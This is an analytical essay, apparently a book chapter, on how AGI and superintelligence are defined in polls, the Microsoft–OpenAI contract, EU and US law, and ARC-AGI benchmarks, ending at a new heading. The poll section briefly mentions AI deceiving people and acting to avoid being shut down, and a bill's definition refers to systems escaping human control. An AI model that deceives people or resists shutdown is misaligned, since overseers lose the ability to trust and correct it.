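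The fall did not recur in Study 3. The 95% confidence intervals implied by its p-values rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale for capability, likelihood or impact. That is fairly strong evidence against a large distraction effect in this setting. However, the results for impact in Studies 2 and 3 differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce. Participants in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement about present harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Half of Study 2's participants were British. Either difference might have contributed to the gap, so Study 2 is worth repeating in its original form.

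### What the headlines could not test

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people stop caring about present harm, but critics such as Hanna and Bender were mostly worried about what regulators do. A person rating risks on a scale can give both present harm and extinction a ten, but legislatures have limited time and editors have limited space on the front page. A closer test of the critics' claim would make participants choose, for example by dividing a fixed sum between a group that fights biased software and one that works on preventing catastrophe.

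Participants saw the headlines only once and answered questions soon afterwards. Years of coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it. By 2024 most participants, including those shown no headlines, had probably already heard warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more warnings. None of the three studies tested legislators, funders or editors, who decide where most of the money and attention go.

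Government decisions give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction drew attention away from present harm. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables about risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar reason for narrowing their 2026 report. Whether present harm received less attention overall depends on what those other bodies did.

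Funding for work on present harm continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, had been $570,000 over five years. The foundation also gave Hanna's institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, much of it on present harm. These grants count against the prediction that money would quickly disappear. But ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, so nobody can tell how much these groups would have received without the extinction warnings.

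Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the wave of extinction coverage than in the months before it. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with fewer searches about copyright but more about the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender. Journalists who report a warning often look for someone to dispute it, so the extinction warnings may have given critics a larger audience.

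### Which warnings people find persuasive

The distraction hypothesis assumes that talk of extinction readily attracts attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that extinction was the least persuasive of six themes. They are campaigners who believe the risk is real and want the public to demand regulation.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worst. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

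This method gives a clear ranking because participants can't call every message compelling. But it can't show how persuasive a message is in absolute terms, so even the lowest-ranked one may persuade some people. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower its theme's average. Mental health, for example, would have scored around the middle without a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Since participants had to choose between themes, the test also can't show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs.

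Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letter, the statement and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. In this case, a present harm seems to have drawn more public interest in regulation than two years of warnings about extinction. The timing doesn't prove that the suicide reports caused the rise in searches, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction had left the public with little attention for present harms.

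### Polls on superhuman AI

Polls on superhuman AI ask people to judge a future technology, and their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, asked 2,000 American adults about two kinds of system. It defined "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a scientific project or treating patients. It defined "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

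The same people gave their opinion of both:

| How companies should develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or only once they can confirm it is safe and controllable | 57% | 64% |
| Neither clearly for nor against | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Opposition was seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, mostly because fewer people were undecided. Support hardly changed. As in GovAI's survey, people were judging a more powerful technology, not just a new name. The description of superhuman AI also mentioned "extreme risks" where the other had "significant risks", and added that the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks.

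Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. Those who scored highest were the most opposed to both kinds of system. Of this group, 71% opposed expert-level AI and 72% opposed superhuman AI, compared with 45% and 49% of those who scored lowest. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who follow news about AI's dangers would therefore score higher, and they probably had more doubts to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that understanding present AI makes people more cautious about future AI.

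Other polls barely define the technology. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans" until they can show they can control it. Some respondents may have pictured a superintelligence and others a chatbot that knows more than they do. Respondents were also asked only whether they agreed, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, as this one does.

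The AI Policy Institute found majority support for government oversight on all eight questions, ranging from 59% to 78%, and presented this as evidence that wording had little effect on the overall result. But the questions asked about different policies, such as national-security testing and mandatory safety standards, so the 19-point range mixes the effect of wording with people's preferences between policies.

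The alternative offered made a much larger difference. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. This 42-point gap is six times the difference between the results for expert-level and superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette poll. Most voters preferred rules to either extreme, so the first result alone would give the false impression that most wanted to stop AI development.

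## 2019 to 2026: AGI and superintelligence as terms in contracts and laws

Lawyers and legislators have to specify which AI systems they mean, unlike voters, who can tell a pollster that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans" without doing so. Somebody will owe money or face a fine depending on which systems a contract or law covers. For almost seven years, one of the largest business deals in AI depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

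### Selling everything short of AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. According to The Decoder, the limit to pre-AGI technologies was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use.

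The 2019 deal between Microsoft and OpenAI classified OpenAI's programs by whether they were AGI, though none yet were. Anything Microsoft could sell was "pre-AGI" by definition. In its press release, Microsoft (2019) described modern AI systems as good at the specific problem they were trained on, and said AGI would help with climate change and health care. Both companies could present their current products as limited steps toward a historic achievement.

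The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract, which defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when a system qualified as AGI. Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property would not cover that system.

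Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to regard every current model as short of AGI. OpenAI had reasons on both sides, because declaring AGI would have freed its best technology from Microsoft, but Microsoft was also paying for its computers. When the Financial Times asked Altman that November whether Microsoft would keep investing, his low estimate of present models was also an argument for more money. He said he hoped it would, because there was still "a long way to go" and much more computing power to build before AGI.

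Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, had the opposite interest. In February 2024 he sued the company, claiming that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. To support this, his complaint cited the "Sparks" paper, in which Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 an early version of AGI.

Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before any court had ruled on GPT-4, and sued again in federal court that August. At the trial in 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". According to The Information, she barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Lawyers could therefore argue about a promise to build AGI for humanity's benefit without proving what AGI is.

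### AGI as $100 billion in profit

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly used a very different test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

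Microsoft, one of those investors, set a target of $92 billion for the return on its investments in OpenAI in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Under the profit test, AGI would therefore arrive at about the point when Microsoft and the others could expect to collect everything due to them. This is a sensible way to protect an investor, but it has little to do with intelligence. Exam results alone, however good, would not have qualified GPT-4 as AGI, but a much weaker program with two billion users and a lot of advertising might have qualified.

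The test was also less precise than its dollar figure suggests, because the definition refers to the *ability* to generate profits. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029. If it earned $20 billion a year starting then, its total would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033. But OpenAI could have argued years earlier that a new model was certain to earn that much, and Microsoft could have replied that only profits already earned prove such an ability.

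It is unclear how much Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, the clause was less of a threat than most public accounts implied.

During this period OpenAI benefited from describing AGI as close. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. A claim like this can attract investors without triggering a contract's AGI terms, because it concerns a future system rather than the present one. The following month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. He preferred to look at economic growth, which was still about 2% a year in developed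 countries.

Nadella's standard is reasonable for judging whether AI has transformed the economy. But no current model could meet it, at a time when OpenAI alone could declare AGI and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). Both men may have meant what they said. Their interests are a reason to check their claims against other evidence, but don't establish which man was right about the models of 2025.

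### From an expert panel to fixed dates

The companies rewrote the deal twice in six months. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced another set of terms, without using the term "AGI" at all:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
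| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's licence is exclusive | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI, since its payments to Microsoft would stop, but it could no longer stop them by announcement alone. In Sher and McKenzie's terms, a panel that rejected weak candidates would have made the label more informative to everyone else, because OpenAI could not have applied it to any model it liked.

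That depended on the panel's criteria. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what evidence would satisfy it. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the "contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, but did not publish it. By then, journalists had reported both the profit test and a version of the charter's definition, and a model could easily meet one and fail the other.

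The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The two companies could measure the computing power used to train a system more easily than they could agree on when it became AGI.

The April terms went further by continuing OpenAI's payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, which seems right. Microsoft now gets the same share whether or not OpenAI's latest model is AGI, so neither company gains anything under the contract by overstating or understating the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Our structure*, a web page that in 2023 excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences, no longer mentions the exclusion.

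Four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said that in his personal view AGI had arrived. Huxiu's commentary *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine", 2026) notes that the remark came after the clause had ended. A year earlier, lawyers might have wondered whether such a remark from OpenAI's president had begun the process that would end Microsoft's payments. The clause may have made executives more careful while it lasted. But Astra was also a stronger model than its predecessors, so the timing doesn't show how much of the change was due to the contract and how much to the technology.

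### What laws use instead

Legislators have mostly avoided making legal duties depend on whether a system is AGI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI" models, defined as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition requires breadth but not human-level ability, even though the term resembles "artificial general intelligence".

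Companies that sell such models in the EU must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", the company must also, among other things, test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A company can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

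The US defence act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI and preparing policy for systems more advanced than existing ones. No company's duties under this provision depend on whether its model has reached AGI.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Developers of an "advanced" AI system, meaning one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would have to submit it to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it. Those who didn't could be fined at least $1 million a day.

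The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", which the programme would have to watch for, as a system that can work by itself for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine that merely matched people would not be superintelligent. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is closer to what other people call AGI, with the added danger of losing human control. A voter who hears that Congress is considering a bill about superintelligence could easily imagine a much more powerful machine than the definition requires.

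President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, selects models for review by a specific ability, which is what they can do in cyberattack and defence. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order doesn't define this term but gave officials 60 days to do so, using classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The service warns that the voluntary review could miss important models if the criteria are too narrow or if developers decline to take part.

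### Which definitions cover GPT-6 Astra?

These definitions treat GPT-6 Astra very differently. The compute thresholds are the easiest to check, even for people outside OpenAI. Huxiu reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a post that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell units. If that means 100,000 graphics chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second (about 40% of its peak rate), together they would do 10<sup>20</sup> a second. At that rate, they would pass the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 28 hours and the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in less than 12 days.

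Training a leading model usually takes weeks or months, so Astra almost certainly exceeds the first threshold and probably exceeds the second. The second is less certain because Huang, who sells the chips, didn't say how long the training run lasted, and some of the chips may have been doing other work.

| Definition | What counts | Does it cover GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI model | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Yes |
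| EU systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | Almost certainly |
| Hawley-Blumenthal "advanced" system | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Probably |
| Executive Order 14409 | Ability in classified cyber tests | Probably |
| 2019 Microsoft contract | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| Reported 2023 profit test | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Unproven |
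| Hawley-Blumenthal "superintelligence" | Human-level ability in most domains, long autonomy and potential to escape control | Disputed |

The answer for the executive order is based on a safety evaluation that Huxiu describes, in which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws. The officials who set the classified criteria could still have chosen a different threshold.

Only the "disputed" rows depend on comparing Astra with people. To apply the 2019 contract, someone would have to decide how to measure "most" work, and whether a model outperforms an accountant if it does the accounts better but can't be held responsible for them. The answer would have been worth billions of dollars to both OpenAI and Microsoft. A company subject to a compute threshold may still want to understate its compute, but an inspector can ask for the training records.

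A compute threshold is easy to measure, but it can miss capable models as methods improve, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be matched in two years with about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The newer model would fall below the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold but not the European one. It therefore matters that the Commission can designate a model by its abilities, and that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition.

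### Forecasts used to justify policy

Politicians can also use the idea of AGI to argue for a policy without putting the term into a law. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that now "we expect this to happen already next year". She used this to argue that the next long-term budget should be flexible enough to respond to new technology.

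That November, dozens of scientists asked her to retract the statement. When asked for evidence to support it, the Commission had cited remarks by the heads of AI companies, including Altman, Huang and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The scientists considered these remarks marketing and wanted the Commission to rely on independent research.

Von der Leyen's critics were right about her sources. A forecast from someone who is raising money for AI needs evidence beyond the forecast itself, and the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had on average given dates decades later. Her forecast was not necessarily wrong, though. AI got much better at difficult reasoning during 2026, and the forecast looks less far-fetched now than it did to her critics. But "approach human reasoning" is so vague that no result could have clearly refuted the forecast.

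Her conclusion didn't depend on the forecast. The EU plans its budget seven years at a time, and nobody in 2025 could say what AI would be able to do in 2034. That uncertainty was a good enough reason for flexibility, whether human-level reasoning was one year away or twenty. The forecast did, however, make present systems sound almost human.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a kind of AI that did not yet exist. The prohibition would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were among the first to sign.

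Superintelligence here meant AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No model of 2025 did this, so the signatories could support the ban and keep using ChatGPT. However, a ban on *developing* something has to apply before the thing exists. Inspectors would have to decide whether a company's present work was leading to superintelligence. This is Dreyfus's problem of the first step again, but now someone could be punished for doing the work.

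A law could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting training compute, or by banning particular research, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves without supervision. In its 2023 letter, the institute had used a simpler threshold, asking companies to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That at least compared new systems with an existing one, though it didn't specify how to measure power. The 2025 statement gave the goal of a law and left the drafting to others. This is normal for a petition, but a company can't tell from the statement which of its current projects would have to stop.

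### Does AGI excuse inaction?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the prospect of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects people's lives. If AGI is inevitable and will change everything, regulating today's systems seems hardly worthwhile. Companies can also treat the faults of their current models as temporary, on the assumption that AGI will not have them.

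AI Now's best example concerns energy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed the climate damage from AI because, he said, people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway. According to AI Now, the reasoning is that more data centres are needed because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. This excuses measurable harm today by appealing to a future benefit that nobody can measure. The same argument would justify almost any harm, since promoters can claim whatever benefits they like for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

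Another of AI Now's examples supports its argument less well. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought broad advances in AI and which AI Now regards as a failure. The administration was worried about Japan and wanted new military technology, and nobody had yet coined the term "AGI". This suggests that governments can overspend on AI for reasons like these, and that removing the term would not stop them.

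One argument for writing laws with future AI in mind is that laws take years to make. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. If a dangerous ability is two years away, a legislature that waits to see it before starting work will act too late. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk as one side of the "evidence dilemma".

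The act's history also shows why early AI laws can have gaps. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because its drafters were thinking about AI built for particular uses, such as sorting job applications. European lawmakers had to add a new category during negotiations. The first draft might have been better if its drafters had taken the idea of general AI more seriously.

Enacted laws give AI Now's argument only limited support. The AI Act has rules for the most powerful models, but it also bans some present uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and regulates others, such as hiring software. New York City has enforced bias audits for automated hiring tools since 2023. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. That autumn California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from models trained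 with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and two weeks later signed another on companion chatbots.

Individual legislators also seem able to address both superintelligence and present harms. A month after proposing their bill on superintelligence, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one to keep AI companions away from children. Two senators and one state are a small sample, but they are among those who take AGI seriously. If talk of AGI worked as an excuse for neglecting present harms, the people who took it most seriously should have been the least interested in those harms.

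AI Now has a stronger case about the US federal government. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had covered bias and fraud as well as more distant dangers. The Congressional Research Service describes the federal approach since then as largely voluntary, with a shift of focus from safety to security. But the administration's stated reasons were innovation and competition. AI Now itself describes the government as the "chief enabler" of a race. A government that wants American companies to win has a reason to avoid regulating them whether they are competing for AGI or only for a large share of the software market.

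Researchers could compare what legislators say with how they vote to find out how much the idea of AGI matters. If legislators who often mention AGI vote against rules for hiring software or deepfakes more than others in their party, that would give AI Now's argument a good deal of support.

Governments can also act on a dangerous ability without deciding what to call the system. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model because of its advanced cyber capabilities. Officials had to judge what the model could do to computer networks, which did not depend on whether it was AGI.

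## 2024 to September 2026: AGI tests and the claim that AGI has arrived

Anyone who wants to announce AGI has to decide whether a model qualifies, though a government can restrict a dangerous model without doing so. By 2026 researchers had proposed several tests for AGI, and companies reported their models' scores on some of them in launch announcements. OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but neither named a test that would show it.

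### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A simple invented puzzle could go like this:

1. In the first pair, the left grid has a red shape made of three squares, a blue one of five and a green one of two. The right grid has only the blue shape. The rule might be "keep the blue shape" or "keep the largest shape".
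2. In the second pair, the left grid has a yellow shape of four squares and a blue one of two. The right grid has only the yellow shape, so the rule can't be "keep the blue shape".
3. The new grid has a blue shape of three squares and a green one of six. The solver should keep the green one.

The puzzle takes hardly any knowledge, and because every puzzle has a different rule, memorising old ones doesn't help much.

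Language models were bad at this until late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the puzzles. On 20 December OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored 75.7% on an unpublished set from the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests. With about 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. Chollet considered this a breakthrough but wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that AGI would be here when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

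The Conversation reported in its headline that an AI system had reached human level on a test for "general intelligence", while New Scientist's headline was that o3 had aced a reasoning test but was still not AGI. The test's name encourages the first reading. Chollet originally called it ARC, for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and the organisers added "AGI" in 2024. If they had followed McDermott's advice and called it G0034, a jump from 5% to 87.5% would have been just as impressive, but fewer people would have taken it for news about AGI. The version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later was different and scored about 53% at its medium setting.

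ARC Prize released harder grid puzzles in 2025. That year's contest attracted 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on the same version of the puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

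ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. In a special run that let GPT-6 Astra write its own software, the model first wrote a program for finding its way around, then added one for the rules of combat and another for predicting the patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

The score depends on which levels a player completes and how many actions the player takes, because someone who needs 1,000 moves to discover a rule has learned less efficiently than someone who needs 20. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. This baseline is slightly tougher than typical human performance because it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

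The first models tested on these games scored very low. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### Levels and totals

ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability, but most definitions of AGI require many. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified systems by breadth and by how well they perform compared with people:

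| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Winograd's blocks program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

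This turns "Is it AGI?" into "Which level is it?", which is easier to discuss. But Morris and colleagues called the lowest level of general AI "Emerging AGI", so people could cite the same table to say that AGI existed in 2023 or that it was four levels away. They also didn't provide a fixed set of tasks, so deciding a new model's level still takes judgement.

Hendrycks and colleagues did supply tasks. Their scale has ten abilities worth up to 10 points each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned these points:

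| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is a weighted average of the share of available points that a model earns for each of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability a weight of 10%.

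Someone mainly interested in office work might give 20% to each of the first four abilities and divide the rest equally among the other six. GPT-5 would then score 79% and GPT-4 39%. Someone who thinks a system that can't remember last week is hardly intelligent might give 40% to storing memories and divide the rest equally among the other nine abilities. GPT-5 would then score 38% and GPT-4 18%.

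The weights also affect how soon AGI appears to be coming. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a model would reach 100% about three and a half years after GPT-5 on equal weights, 15 months on the office weights and seven and a half years on the memory weights. None of these projections is very reliable, because the score for storing memories did not rise between the two models.

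However, as long as none of the weights is zero, they can't change whether a model counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, which requires full marks for every ability. Their totals are therefore more useful for following progress on each ability than for judging how close a model is to AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In an interview recorded before the launch, he had said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

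Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that had built the data centre. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected AI companies to start slowing down voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

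Huang had made the same claim in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company (Fortune, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he didn't mention this standard in September. Astra had not met it. An analyst told Roytburg that such a company remained hypothetical until an AI agent, or one person with a model, built one. Huang had already applied the AGI label to weaker systems, so by Sher and McKenzie's reasoning his post gave people little reason to think that Astra was different.

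AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's own phrases, systems "generally smarter than humans", which isn't a test either. In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans the phrase referred to, what the systems had to be smarter at, and with what tools.

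### 62.7% and 99.9%

The results that came closest to a test of AGI were Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the model with two different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, rather like a chess player who forgets the game after every move and has to rely on a notebook. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize tried both with different amounts of reasoning:

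| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest reasoning effort setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without the adapter. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning therefore mattered much more than its reasoning effort setting.

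Both numbers are defensible. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with the people who played the games, since they kept their memories between moves. It is also closer to what customers can use, because it relies on documented features open to any developer. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should solve the games under those conditions, though it is odd to expect a machine to match people without giving it a memory like theirs.

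The adapter score measures a model combined with its software, and the software can make a large difference. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. Opus 5 had come out in July, and Huang hadn't called it AGI.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had tested with a different harness, the standard one. This made the improvement look like 92 points when the like-for-like figure was 55. It was a distortion in the strict sense because the correct comparison was available, and The Next Web admitted making the mistake in its own coverage. The mismatch between harnesses could have misled readers even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

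Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way, and acknowledged that this was no longer true of the best models. Astra cost more per game than the human players did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is about $139 a game if it covered all 135 games, and more if it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished.

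ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small sample of those skills. The games have fixed rules, clear endings and no element of chance, whereas a new employee may have to work out goals that are unclear and still changing. An AGI should be able to win these games, but winning them doesn't show that a system can do everything else. ARC Prize had said this when it launched the test in March, before it saw Astra's score.

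### The case that AGI is already here

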